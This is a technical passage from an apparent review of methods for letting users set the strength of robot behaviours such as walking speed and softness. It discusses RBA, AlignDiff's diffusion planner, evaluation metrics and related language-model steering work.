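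| RBA-Global, language | 100 (3.1) | 100 (2.5) | 80 (6.4) | 95 (3.8) |
| RBA-Local | 70 (7.1) | 70 (12.2) | 55 (6.5) | 95 (5.5) |
| RBA-Local, language | 90 (5.8) | 80 (10.8) | 60 (4.2) | 90 (5.2) |
| Preference learning | 100 (162.3) | 60 (159.5) | 5 (–) | 100 (84.6) |

RBA-Global reached 76 of the 80 targets, RBA-Local 58 and preference learning 53. On Walker, preference learning always succeeded too, but needed about 23 times as many answers as RBA-Global. The differences between the index and language versions are mostly small, since each trial counts for five percentage points. The average numbers of answers leave out failed trials, which makes the methods that failed most look better than they were. On the snake, for example, RBA-Local's language version matched RBA-Global's average of 4.2 answers but reached only 12 targets, compared with 17 for RBA-Global.

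The baseline had to learn everything from the user, while the other methods started with about 200 labelled examples from the developers. Guan and colleagues argue that this labelling effort is spread over all later users. Ordering 200 clips by human comparison would take roughly 2,500 answers for Walker's two attributes. RBA-Global saves each Walker user about 81 answers, so the total saved would match the labelling effort after about 31 users. A household robot with thousands of owners would easily pass that number, but a laboratory with one robot and one preferred gait might do better with the baseline.

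They repeated the experiment with a tolerance five to ten times as strict. RBA-Global then reached 53 of the 80 targets, RBA-Local 28 and preference learning 18. The average number of answers for RBA-Global rose by 2.8 to 4.2, depending on the task. This is close to the two or three extra halvings that binary search needs when the levels are five to ten times finer. So the search worked as intended in the successful trials, but in the other third the system couldn't produce the behaviour.

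#### Simulated users

Programs supplied both the training labels and the users' answers, and programmed measures decided whether a trial had succeeded. The simulated users detected every difference, however small, and used the same definition of "soft" as the program that labelled the clips. A real user might not see the change from one step of the search to the next, or might call a walk heavy because the torso sways.

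*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared scripted labels with a crowd's answers on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. Scripted labels were a good substitute in some circumstances, and policies could perform similarly even when the two sets of labels didn't agree strongly. This is mildly reassuring, but a formula is much more reliable for telling whether a robot is running than whether its walk is soft.

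There is better evidence that people can use controls of this kind. In *Online Behavior Modification* (2024), 23 non-experts painted with a robot and continuously adjusted its style of movement. Eighty-two per cent agreed that the system gave them control, compared with 30 per cent for a robot that painted by itself, and 83 per cent preferred the adjustable robot to the autonomous one. But the designers had specified the adjustable features in advance, so the study didn't test features learned from comparisons.

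#### Behaviour from a library

Guan and colleagues ran the policies and scripts that had produced the recordings, collected a large set of new clips and showed the user the one with the highest total reward, rather than training a new policy for each request. The baseline chose its behaviour in the same way, so the comparison between methods is fair in this respect.

However, the experiments leave the reward model largely untested as a reward. Every clip in the library came from a hard-coded motion or a policy trained with a carefully designed reward, so even a poor choice was a competent walk. An agent trained on the learned reward will try movements that aren't in the library, and may find some that earn a high reward without being soft or even stable, which the experiments couldn't reveal.

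The library also made the reward model unnecessary, because a program could have scored every clip with the strength model and shown the one nearest to the target. A reward for each state is needed only when an agent learns from it, and the experiments left out that step. Guan and colleagues chose to learn a reward because reinforcement learning and other optimisation methods can use it, and because earlier results suggest that learning a reward first is more robust than learning a policy directly.

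Dong and colleagues later rebuilt the system for Walker and found that it matched targets poorly. Their version chose among the policies' actions at every state, starting from random positions, and each policy behaved erratically outside its own style of walking. Choosing whole clips avoids that problem, so the result doesn't contradict the success rates above. But it suggests that a library of specialised policies would work poorly on a robot that has to change its gait while moving.

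### Failures at the extremes

Both methods failed more often when the target was close to the end of a scale, such as a very soft or very reckless movement. In the failed Walker trial where a slightly higher target didn't lengthen the step, the user kept asking for more and the target kept rising, but the walk stayed the same. In a lane-change trial, the car didn't increase its distance from the following vehicle while the sharpness of its steering was near the bottom of the scale. RBA-Local sometimes returned the anchor unchanged, as it did on Walker when the robot was already taking very large steps and the user asked for a softer walk.

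RBA-Global's reward model fails where its strength scores stay accurate. Guan and colleagues explain that the strength model has to learn only one order of the clips for each attribute, while the reward model has to learn a new order for every possible target, of which there are almost infinitely many. To improve the reward model, they suggest better training and more expressive networks.

The way the program draws targets may contribute. If clips are spread evenly over two attributes, only one in a hundred is in the top tenth for both, so the reward model rarely trains on such a target. Drawing extreme targets more often would be an easy remedy to test. Another possible cause is that the library holds few clips near an extreme combination. That could also explain why the snake was the hardest task for RBA-Global, since with ten levels per attribute, three attributes make 1,000 combinations,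 compared with 100 for two.

RBA-Local's unchanged clips may have a similar cause. The wrong answers in its training are random clips, few of which are near-copies of the anchor, so the reward model gets little training in rejecting an unchanged clip. Guan and colleagues suggest that RBA-Local's more complex design may have affected its performance.

Some requests may also be physically impossible, like a very long step that lands very softly, and the system should tell a user who keeps asking for one. *Persona Dosing* (2026) describes a way to identify unreachable requests when adjusting how strongly a language model shows a trait. A program tries a range of settings, measures how much of the trait appears at each, and fits a curve that never falls. It then picks the lowest setting that reaches the requested level, and marks levels outside the measured range as unreachable. For RBA-Global,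 a designer could fit the same kind of curve to the step size that each target produces. Where the curve is flat, raising the target would have no effect, so the search could skip that range.

### Learning without a Bradley–Terry reward

Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward is still a common way to learn from comparisons of behaviour, and *PrefO2O* (2026) is a recent example. Other researchers have looked for methods that handle wrong or circular answers better.

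Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, argue that Bradley–Terry rewards can overfit the order within each pair, which is harmful when labels contain mistakes or the clips look alike. Their method puts all the winning clips in one set and the losing clips in another. A network learns to encode clips so that samples from the same set get similar codes and samples from different sets get different ones. The reward at each step is the similarity between the agent's behaviour so far and the code for the winning set. A few wrong labels have little effect because the code summarises the whole set. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, policies trained on this reward scored 31 per cent higher on average than those from competing methods.

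The method doesn't let the user set a target strength. If annotators say which walk is softer, the winning set contains every walk that was judged softer than its partner, including middling walks that were paired with heavy ones. When softness is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the pairs are random, the winners have an average softness of 0.67. The reward then favours whatever is typical of that set. A designer could assemble a separate set of clips for each level, and Rajaram and colleagues used a hand-picked set in one of their tests. But someone would have to choose the clips, and a strength model is the easiest way to do that.

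*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes agents that never receive a reward. A transformer trains on many tasks, then works out a new one from comparisons in its input, without further training. The agents don't use the Bradley–Terry model, but in the paper's tests a program simulated the human judges by sampling their answers from it. A user would show such an agent what they want by comparing clips, and would have to compare more clips whenever that changed.

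Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, go further and allow preferences that no score can represent. One of their examples is a judge who looks at a robot's position, speed and stability and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. Suppose three walks rank as follows:

| Walk | Position | Speed | Stability |
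|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

B beats A on speed and stability, C beats B on position and stability, and A beats C on position and speed. No walk beats both of the others, so the researchers look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. $M(z, z')$ is the probability that the judge prefers $z$ to $z'$, minus one half, and the policy's average $M$ against any other policy must be at least zero. When the three preferences are equally strong, choosing each walk with probability one third meets this condition.

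Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that such a policy exists under standard conditions and needs no memory of earlier states. They also prove that a computer can find it exactly in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, as with an ordinary reward. This is useful for questions about which behaviour people want, where circular answers are common.

This method doesn't help a user who wants a particular level of softness. If the comparisons record which walk is softer, the policy that no other policy can beat is the softest one available, so the agent goes to the extreme again. Annotators could instead say which of two walks is closer in softness to a reference clip, and the method would then find a policy that matches the reference. But every new level would need a new round of human answers, whereas RBA-Global generates the same kind of label from its scores without further human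 answers.

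## Policies that take a requested strength as input

With a learned reward, each new user request requires either training an agent on the reward or searching a library for clips that score highly on it. AlignDiff instead trains a single policy that takes the requested strengths as input. Dong and colleagues run the strength model over all the recordings and attach the results as labels, then train the policy to imitate the recordings with the labels as an extra input. To make a request, the user sets that input to the strengths they want.

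For this step, a program cuts Walker's recordings into segments of 32 time steps, or about one second. Without overlap, the 3.2 million steps make 100,000 segments, each labelled with five strengths.

Relabelling makes every recording a correct example of some request. A shuffling walk with a humanness of 0.2 is a good answer to a request for 0.2, so training can use bad walks as well as good ones. Because the policy imitates recordings instead of maximising a score, training doesn't push it towards strange movements that the strength model overrates. But the policy also learns any mistakes in the labels. If the strength model gives a stiff, upright walk a humanness of 0.9, the policy learns that walk as one way to meet a request for 0.9.

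### Generating movement from noise

AlignDiff's policy is a planner built on a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *Diffusion Model for Planning* (Ubukata, Li and Tei, 2024) traces this use of diffusion models to Diffuser, a 2022 system that generates all the time steps of a plan at once instead of one after another.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a recorded segment $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

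$$x_t = \sqrt{\xi_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\xi_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\xi_t$ falls from near 1 (almost no noise) to near 0 (almost all noise). The network receives the noisy segment and the noise level, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

Suppose one entry in the segment, such as a knee angle, is 0.8, the noise for that entry is −0.5 and $\xi_t$ is 0.64. The noisy entry is then 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. If the network correctly predicts −0.5, the program can recover the original entry as (0.34 + 0.3)/0.8 = 0.8.

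To generate a new segment, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to predict what to remove. Removing everything at once works badly, because many different walks could have produced the same very noisy segment, and the network's estimate is close to their average. The average of a step with the left leg forward and a step with the right leg forward has both feet together. The program therefore uses the estimate to make a slightly less noisy segment and repeats the process, and the segment gradually becomes one particular walk.

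Dong and colleagues train with 200 noise levels. To generate a plan, they use a shortcut called DDIM, which visits only 10 of these levels for Hopper and Walker and 20 for Humanoid. At each level visited, they also write the robot's current state into the start of the plan, so that the generated movement continues from that state.

### Strength tokens and the mask

The network also needs the user's request. AlignDiff first rounds each target strength down to one of a fixed number of levels $V$, then gives every combination of attribute and level its own number, called a token:

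$$\text{token}_i = \lfloor V v_i \rfloor + (i-1)V$$

Here $v_i$ is the target for attribute $i$, and the brackets mean rounding down. A target of exactly 1 counts as slightly less than 1, so it falls in the top level. Speed is first on Walker's list and humanness is fifth. With 100 levels, a speed of 0.3 becomes token 30 and a humanness of 0.9 becomes token 490. The network learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each token.

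The mask acts on these vectors. It leaves an attribute's vector unchanged if the user cares about that attribute and replaces it with zeros otherwise. A request for a speed of 0 enters the network as the vector for token 0, while an ignored speed enters as a row of zeros. If the program applied the mask to the target strength itself, both would enter as the number 0, and the network couldn't distinguish "as slow as possible" from "any speed will do".

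Dong and colleagues tested a version that replaced this encoder with an ordinary network and used 0 for every attribute the user hadn't requested. They scored each version by how often, and how closely, the walk's strengths matched the target. On Walker with scripted labels, the score was 0.621 with the encoder and 0.544 with the ordinary network.

The simpler version made more errors, as expected, but the test doesn't isolate the confusion over zero because that version also lost the tokens and the attention layer that combines them. Its results were also erratic (±0.081, against ±0.023 for the full system). If the confusion were the main cause, most of the extra errors would involve targets near 0, but the paper doesn't break the errors down. A more direct test would keep the ordinary network and give it the mask as a separate set of inputs.

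The number of levels matters less. On Hopper, the score was 0.597 with ten levels, 0.626 with 50 and 0.628 with 100. With 50 levels, rounding moves a target by at most 0.02, and the policy came that close to its target in only about a tenth of trials, so finer levels made little difference.

During training, the program hides attributes at random, so the network learns to handle partial requests. Sometimes it hides all of them, so the network also learns to predict the noise without any request. The planner uses this ability in its next step.

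### From a request to an action

A diffusion model that receives a request may follow it only loosely, because most of what makes a plausible walk is the same for every request. AlignDiff strengthens the effect with *classifier-free guidance*. At each noise level the network makes two predictions, one with the request ($\epsilon_{\text{req}}$) and one with every attribute masked ($\epsilon_{\text{none}}$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

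$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{req}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{none}}$$

Dong and colleagues set $w$ to 1.5. If the two predictions for some entry are 0.4 and 0.3, the program uses 2.5 × 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. With a humanness target of 0.5, guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes middling walks from walks in general, so it isn't the same as asking for more humanness. A larger $w$ made the robot change its behaviour faster but could produce plans it couldn't carry out, while a smaller one made the change slower and more reliable.

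The planner generates several plans from different random noise, and the strength model scores each one. Suppose the user wants a speed of 0.3 and a humanness of 0.9 and has masked the other attributes:

| Plan | Speed | Humanness | Squared distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.0425 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.0900 |

Plan B is nearest, so the robot executes its first action. The planner then discards the rest, observes the new state and starts again from fresh noise.

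Planning again after every action lets the robot recover from a slip, but the robot never carries out a whole plan. The scores describe a full second of movement, and the robot performs only the first 1/32 of it before planning again. If each plan matches the requested strength well, the resulting walk usually will too, because a robot in mid-stride has to finish the stride, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

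This selection uses the strength model a second time, so the same error can affect both the training data and the choice of plan. If the model overrates stiff, upright walks, they become training examples of high humanness, and plans that contain them are then more likely to be selected. Dong and colleagues don't report results without the selection or without guidance, so it's unclear how much either contributes.

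The whole system performs worse when the strength model is trained on too few comparisons. On Hopper, cutting the scripted labels from 10,000 to 2,000 lowered the matching score only from 0.628 to 0.621, but cutting them to 500 lowered it to 0.526. These labels covered speed and jump height, so the figures don't indicate how many comparisons are needed to measure humanness.

### Changing the request in words

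Because the target is an input, the user can change it between any two actions. Conversational requests use the halving rule described earlier, which changes a target $v$ to $(v+1)/2$ for "more" and to $v/2$ for "less". A program identifies the attribute and direction the user means by picking the stored instruction closest to the request. It compares them using Sentence-BERT, a language model that converts similar sentences into similar lists of numbers.

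In one demonstration, Walker began with a speed target of 0.5. "Please move faster" raised it to 0.75, and "Keep increasing your speed" raised it to 0.875. "You can slow down your pace now" should then have lowered it to 0.4375, but the paper lists 0.3875, probably a misprint.

The rule also ignores degree, so "slightly faster" and "much faster" have the same effect. It is good enough when a person watches the robot and keeps correcting it. An instructor got Walker across gaps and past obstacles, which were not in its training recordings, by adjusting its speed, torso height and stride as it moved.

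### The cost in time

Planning each Walker action takes 0.286 seconds with ten rounds of noise removal. The clips that people judged play at 30 time steps per second, and a robot moving at that pace needs a new action every 0.033 seconds, so the planner is almost nine times too slow. A simulation can be paused during planning, but a real robot would fall over. Planning takes 0.145 seconds with five rounds and 0.089 seconds with three, which is still nearly three times too slow.

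Dong and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy with five rounds instead of ten, but the figures look mixed up. The 0.628 they list for ten rounds on Walker matches their main result for Hopper. The 0.621 they list for five rounds matches their main Walker result, which used ten rounds.

Later planners save time in other ways. Ubukata and colleagues describe DiffuserLite, which plans a rough outline before filling in detail and can be added to other diffusion planners. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) presents a method that keeps the previous plan, inserts the robot's new state and refines the result, usually with a single round of noise removal. This suits a steady walk, but if the user suddenly asks for a different gait, one round may not be enough to rewrite the old plan, and the robot may need a new one. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and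 Effective Decision Making* (2025) instead trains a faster model to replace the planner. On a laptop, this model made more decisions per second than any diffusion planner in the comparison.

### Simpler designs

A policy can take strengths as input without planning. Dong and colleagues compared AlignDiff with two such designs and with a policy trained on a learned reward. All of them used the same strength model.

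In *goal-conditioned imitation*, a small network receives the current state, the targets and the mask, and outputs a bell curve over possible actions. Training maximises the probability of the recorded action under that curve. The network has no memory and predicts only the next action. It also has trouble when two recordings have the same strengths but the robot moves differently in them. If the knee bends in one and straightens in the other, a single bell curve peaks between the two, so the most likely action matches neither recording.

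*Sequence modelling* adds memory by using a transformer that reads the request as the first item in a sequence, followed by the robot's recent states and actions, and predicts the next action. The design comes from Decision Transformer, where the request is the total reward the agent should collect. Recent movement can remove some of the ambiguity by showing which kind of walk is in progress. But the network trains on squared error, so where ambiguity remains it still predicts an average of the possible actions.

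AlignDiff matched targets better than either design, but the comparison doesn't show that planning was the reason. The sequence model had three layers of width 128, while AlignDiff's Walker network had twelve of width 384. A transformer's weight count grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, so AlignDiff's network was about 36 times as large. Replacing the bell curve with a more flexible output might also have helped, since a network can learn to turn noise into actions as well as whole plans.

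### Scores in a robot's prompt

Robot policies from 2026 take this last approach. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan et al., 2026) trains a robot arm on human comparisons. Annotators watch two recordings and say which is better on each of several qualities, such as speed, carefulness or hygiene. For some tasks, they name the qualities themselves. In a task where the robot puts toast on a plate, annotators used 41 different labels across 295 pairs of recordings.

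A Bradley–Terry model learns to score any recording on any named quality. The researchers standardise each quality's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then write them into the robot's instructions as text. For example, instructions for sending a cube to the orange bowl give that bowl a score of 2.0 and the blue and yellow bowls scores slightly below zero. The policy starts from a large pretrained robot model and learns to imitate recordings that carry these scores. It generates actions from noise in batches of 16, without comparing candidate plans. The robot executes eight actions from each batch before the policy generates more, which gives the policy more time for each decision than AlignDiff has.

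One simulated task required the arm to place a nut quickly on the right-hand of two pegs. The original recordings included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right, so none showed the requested combination. After training, the robot placed the nut on the right peg every time and took 253 steps on average, compared with 348 for a policy that imitated the recordings without scores. With the request reversed, the same policy placed the nut on the left peg every time, in 242 steps.

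On a real robot arm, the policy put a cube in the requested bowl, out of three, in 81 per cent of 20 trials. Across four real tasks, it succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a version trained on a single overall preference with a similar number of answers for most tasks.

These tests cover only requests for the fastest movement or for one particular bowl, so they don't show whether a score of 0.5 produces a speed halfway between those produced by 0 and 1. The policy also has no mask, so every request must include a value for every quality on a fixed list. Torne and colleagues say that how to choose suitable values is an open problem.

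### Labels for two opposite styles

People would not need to compare thousands of clips if the recordings already formed a line from one extreme to the other. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on a simulated arm that wipes a table and a real one that helps a person fold a T-shirt. The wiping recordings range from gentle to firm, and the folding recordings from loose to tight. People would only have to describe one recording from each end, though in the experiments a language model wrote the descriptions.

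One network, the encoder, compresses each recording to a single number $z$, and a second predicts the robot's actions from its current state and $z$. To predict well, the second network needs $z$ to contain whatever distinguishes one recording from another. A further term in the loss arranges these numbers evenly:

$$\big(|z_i - z_j| - \beta\, d(\xi_i, \xi_j)\big)^2$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the states of two recordings at matching moments, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor that the network learns. Two recordings that differ twice as much should end up twice as far apart.

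When the robot is in use, a language model (GPT-4o mini) picks a new value of $z$ based on the user's request, the range of $z$, its current value and descriptions of the two ends. Unlike AlignDiff's halving rule, it adjusts the size of the change to the degree requested. Its instructions are to move $z$ by 10 to 20 per cent of the range for "slightly more" and 30 to 40 per cent for "much more". It is also told that the styles vary linearly, so it has little to work out for itself.

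The method came closer to the requested style than policies that took the description directly as input. Those policies did about as well when their training data included descriptions of all five wiping styles, but much worse when it included only two. The term that spaces the numbers evenly made little difference in wiping but a large one in folding. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a fold "a bit more loosely than before", the robot loosened it step by step with this method, while with the other policies the fold soon stopped changing. A second language model wrote the requests, so the experiments don't show how well the system handles vaguer requests from people.

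This approach could replace comparisons for an attribute that accounts for most of the difference between recordings, as pressure does in wiping. Torso height might be such an attribute if someone recorded Walker at several heights and kept everything else the same. Walker's actual recordings vary in speed, height and stride at once, so a single number would mostly capture whichever of these changes the robot's states the most. Walking is also rhythmic, so two identical walks half a stride apart would look very different when compared moment by moment, and a program would have to line up the steps first.

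The encoder fails on humanness for a more basic reason. A limp, a shuffle and a stiff march may all differ from each other by about the same amount, but three points on a line can't be equally far apart. The encoder would have to put one of them in the middle, and the distances between the robot's states don't show which one people would find most human. Robledo and colleagues limit their method to one quality at a time and leave combinations such as "firmly but slowly" to later work.

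### Labels from measurements

A program can label the recordings without people when a formula can measure the attribute. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measures qualities such as the time a task takes, the jerkiness of the robot's actions or the tilt of a tray. It divides the recordings into four equal groups, from worst to best, and trains a policy that takes the group number as input. Because the groups depend only on rank, one extreme recording can't stretch the scale as it can in AlignDiff.

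The policy then improves by using data from its own attempts. The robot attempts the task many times with the best group as its target, and the program keeps the successful attempts and measures what they achieved. An attempt that aimed for group 3 but only reached group 1's standard goes into group 1. The program recalculates the groups with the new recordings included and trains a new policy from scratch.

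In a simulated assembly task, the first policy took 194 steps when asked for the fastest group and 308 when asked for the slowest. After five rounds of training, the policy took 120 steps when asked for the fastest group. Running the first policy more times did not replace the repeated training. In a separate test of smoothness, the researchers ran the first policy 1,800 times, as many attempts as the full procedure used, and no success was as smooth as a typical one from the final policy.

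The method also worked on real robots. An arm taking cans from a conveyor belt picked up 13.0 per minute, compared with 8.2 under ordinary imitation. An arm carrying wine glasses on a tray tilted the tray 27 per cent less, and its success rate rose from 31 to 42 per cent, although people operating the robot remotely had succeeded in only 13 per cent of their attempts.

Kang and colleagues found that using more than four groups made the robot slightly faster but less likely to succeed, because each group then contained fewer examples. AlignDiff's matching score on Hopper, however, improved when the number of levels rose from ten to 50. These results are compatible because Kang and colleagues mostly asked for the best group, while Dong and colleagues asked for targets across the whole scale. A designer who wants fine control needs enough recordings at each level. Because the groups are recalculated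 every round, "level 2" refers to a different speed each time, so a user's saved setting would not keep its meaning.

Measurements could replace human comparisons for Walker's speed and torso height, where workers who chose a clip agreed with the simulator at least 97 per cent of the time. Stride length can also be measured once someone decides how to treat falls. A formula based on the feet's speed at landing may capture most of softness, but a designer should check it against a few hundred human answers before relying on it. Humanness still needs human comparisons because there is nothing to measure in their place.

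The strength model could replace the formula in this procedure, but the repeated rounds would then be risky. Each round adds the highest-scoring movements, including any that the model overrates because they are unlike its training clips. The next policy would imitate those movements, and the error would grow. Torne and colleagues reduce this danger by having people compare new recordings in every round, which requires more human work.

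### Requested levels in language models

Developers of language models have used the same recipe as AlignDiff since 2023, but with ratings instead of comparisons. In SteerLM, as *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, a model learns to predict how people would score a response from 0 to 4 on attributes such as correctness and coherence. Developers use this model to label a large collection of responses, then train the assistant to produce each response from its prompt and labels. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) lists humour among the attributes that people annotated for the original SteerLM. Someone using the assistant can request, for example, a humour of 1 and a helpfulness of 4. *HelpSteer*'s tests set every attribute to 4 except where they demonstrate this control, so they give little evidence about the levels in between.

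Training on labelled examples doesn't ensure that a new response has the requested levels, a weakness that *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out in the original method. SteerLM 2.0 tries to correct it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{levels}, \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{levels} \mid \text{response}, \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The assistant is trained to approximate a distribution in which a response is likely if it suits the prompt and the predictor would probably give it the requested levels. AlignDiff addresses the same weakness by scoring several plans and keeping the one nearest the requested levels, but it does this at every action instead of once in training.

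Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, instead put the level in the prompt, asking three medium-sized models for levels 0 to 4 of humour, formality, politeness and other qualities. What a humour level of 3 meant depended on each model's interpretation, because the levels were not derived from ratings or comparisons. Comparisons were used only in the evaluation, where GPT-4.1, a stronger model, judged which of two responses showed more of the quality, and the researchers checked whether the resulting order matched the requested one.

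Llama scored 0.76 for humour when writing arguments, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Its score fell to 0.51 when the prompt also fixed a level of persuasiveness. The two other models scored 0.95 and 0.92 for humour alone, and both scored 0.88 with persuasiveness added. The test measures only order, so a model could score well even if its five responses were almost equally funny.

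*GenCtrl* (2026) reports the formality levels that a small model, Qwen3-4B, reached when asked for specific percentages. The model was given five example sentences with their formality and, after each attempt, the level it had reached. When asked for 25.65 per cent, it ended at 25.24, and when asked for 76.19, it ended at 76.31 after an earlier attempt scored 64.04. When asked for 96.31, it stayed between 99.6 and 99.8 despite repeated feedback. It mostly reused the example closest to the request, so it could control formality only as finely as the examples were spaced.

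*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns phrases in a prompt, such as "funny", into sliders that change the probability of each next word as the model writes. In a study, twelve people came closer to a target style with the sliders than with prompts alone. The method needs no strength labels, so users can make a slider for any quality they can name. A slider's position sets how hard the system pushes the text towards "funny", much like the guidance scale in AlignDiff, but doesn't correspond to a measured level of funniness.

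None of these assistants gets its strength levels from human comparisons, although SteerLM could with little change. A strength model trained on answers to "which reply is more formal?" could label the responses in place of the rating predictor. This seems especially worth trying for tone, because raters who agree on which of two replies is more formal may still disagree on whether to rate that reply 2 or 3.

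## Whether the agent shows the strength requested

A policy that accepts a target strength doesn't necessarily reach it. To measure how close AlignDiff comes, Dong and colleagues ran many trials, each with a random starting position, random targets and a random mask. After each trial they scored the robot's movement with the strength model, then averaged the absolute differences between scores and targets over the requested attributes. If a user asks for a speed of 0.3 and a humanness of 0.9 and the model scores the walk at 0.4 and 0.7, the error is 0.15.

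They plotted the share of trials with an error below each threshold, with the thresholds on a logarithmic axis, and reported the area under the curve. A larger area is better, but the area isn't a success rate. If the axis runs from 0.01 to 1, a robot that misses by 0.1 in every trial gets an area of 0.5. Halving the error to 0.05 raises the area to 0.65, and doubling it to 0.2 lowers the area to 0.35. Cutting an error from 0.04 to 0.02, which few users would notice, therefore raises the area as much as cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2.

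The table gives the average area over the three robots.

| Method | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned imitation | 0.285 | 0.296 |
| Sequence modelling | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| Policy trained on a learned reward | 0.370 | 0.332 |
| AlignDiff | 0.525 | 0.465 |

AlignDiff scores highest, but even a useless policy can score about 0.25. On Humanoid with scripted labels, the other three methods scored between 0.252 and 0.258, although Dong and colleagues report that they failed to learn useful policies. AlignDiff's 0.327 on that robot is only slightly better. Its scores of 0.628 on Hopper and 0.621 on Walker are much more convincing. On Hopper, its error was below 0.1 in about 90 per cent of trials.

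### One network as labeller, selector and grader

The strength model that graded these trials had also labelled the training recordings and chosen among the plans. If it overrates stiff, upright walks, it overrates them in the final grade too, so the error stays hidden. Even a model that had learned torso height instead of humanness could produce a large area, because the area shows only whether the planner can produce movement that the model scores as requested.

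The shared grader also gives AlignDiff an advantage. All four methods learned from the same scores, but only AlignDiff uses the grader before every action. It would be fairer to train two strength models, each on half of the 4,000 human labels, and use one in the system and the other for grading. That would expose mistakes peculiar to one network, but not mistakes in the labels themselves, such as counting every fall as less human, because both networks would learn them.

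### Sorting by people

Dong and colleagues also ran a more independent check, using human evaluators. For each method, they set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, recorded five seconds of movement at each level and shuffled the three clips. In 2,160 questionnaires, 424 evaluators matched the clips to the low, middle and high levels, using each level at most once and answering "None" for any clip they couldn't place.

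The table compares AlignDiff's areas with the percentage of correct sorting.

| Robot | Area, scripted | Area, human | Sorting, scripted | Sorting, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.628 | 0.485 | 85.45 | 95.24 |
| Walker | 0.621 | 0.597 | 70.23 | 93.75 |
| Humanoid | 0.327 | 0.313 | 65.97 | 66.10 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.465 | 73.88 | 85.03 |
| Walker, humanness only | – | 0.615 | – | 93.33 |
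| Humanoid, humanness only | – | 0.396 | – | 72.88 |

Guessing would get the whole order right one time in six, or about 17 per cent. If the researchers counted correctly placed clips instead of whole orders, guessing would score 33 per cent. AlignDiff scored far above both figures. Some other methods scored far below them, including goal-conditioned imitation, with 0 on Hopper, and sequence modelling, with 2.55 on Walker, both with human labels. Evaluators probably answered "None" because the three clips looked alike, so these low scores may mean the request had no visible effect.

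AlignDiff had the largest area and the highest sorting accuracy on every robot, with either kind of label. The shared grader alone therefore does not explain its lead over the other methods.

The humanness result for Humanoid is weaker than it looks. A two-legged walk, a one-legged limp and a collapse should be easy to sort, so an error rate of more than a quarter suggests that the robot often failed to reach the requested level. The sample may also be as small as 59 answers, the fewest that could give 72.88 per cent (43 right), in which case chance could move the figure by about 11 points either way. Walker's evaluators had some extra help, because they first saw three seconds of its earlier movement with the current strength of the attribute.

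#### Why the two measures disagree about human labels

Human labels lowered the average area but raised the sorting accuracy. About four-fifths of the fall in area comes from Hopper. The improvement in sorting comes almost entirely from Hopper and Walker.

Dong and colleagues suggest that scripted labels gave larger areas because they contain no noise. The comparison is also uneven, because each area is measured by a separate strength model, trained on that kind of label and with its own scale, and the systems with human labels had to match humanness as well. A smaller area therefore doesn't mean that the robot's movement was further from what people wanted.

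Evaluators judged all the clips by eye, which probably favoured human labels. A program treats a tiny difference in jump height as a definite win, so a scripted scale can use up much of its range on differences nobody can see. Annotators call such pairs "equal", which pulls their scores together and leaves more of the range for visible differences. Clips made at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 should then differ more visibly. Dong and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that human labels add an intuition scripts lack. They didn't test it, but could by comparing the real speeds the two versions produce at the three levels.

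#### What sorting leaves open

Sorting the clips tests whether people see the walks in the requested order, but not whether the strengths are spaced as requested. If requests for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 produced walks that people would place at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, everyone could still sort them correctly. Sorting also doesn't show whether people can tell 0.6 from 0.7, or whether the most human of the three walks looks human at all. To test spacing, researchers could add clips at more levels and ask whether the middle one looks closer to the low end or the high end.

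Dong and colleagues also used t-tests to look for bias in the questionnaire. They found no significant difference in accuracy between men and women (p = 0.82) or between people with and without experience of AI (p = 0.89), and concluded that it was unbiased. But a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference. If the groups were equal in size and each questionnaire counted as a separate observation, the tests could easily miss a real gap of three or four points. It would be better to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and check that the plausible range for the true gap lies within it. Even if the groups were equally accurate, the questionnaire could still be biased, because a misleading definition of humanness could affect everybody in the same way.

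### Checks against real speed and height

The simulator measures Walker's speed and torso height directly, so these can be checked without the strength model. Dong and colleagues drew targets evenly from 0 to 1 and plotted them against the real speed and height of the resulting walks. AlignDiff's walks covered the range in the recordings and filled some gaps between them, which suggests that it can produce intermediate behaviour absent from the recordings.

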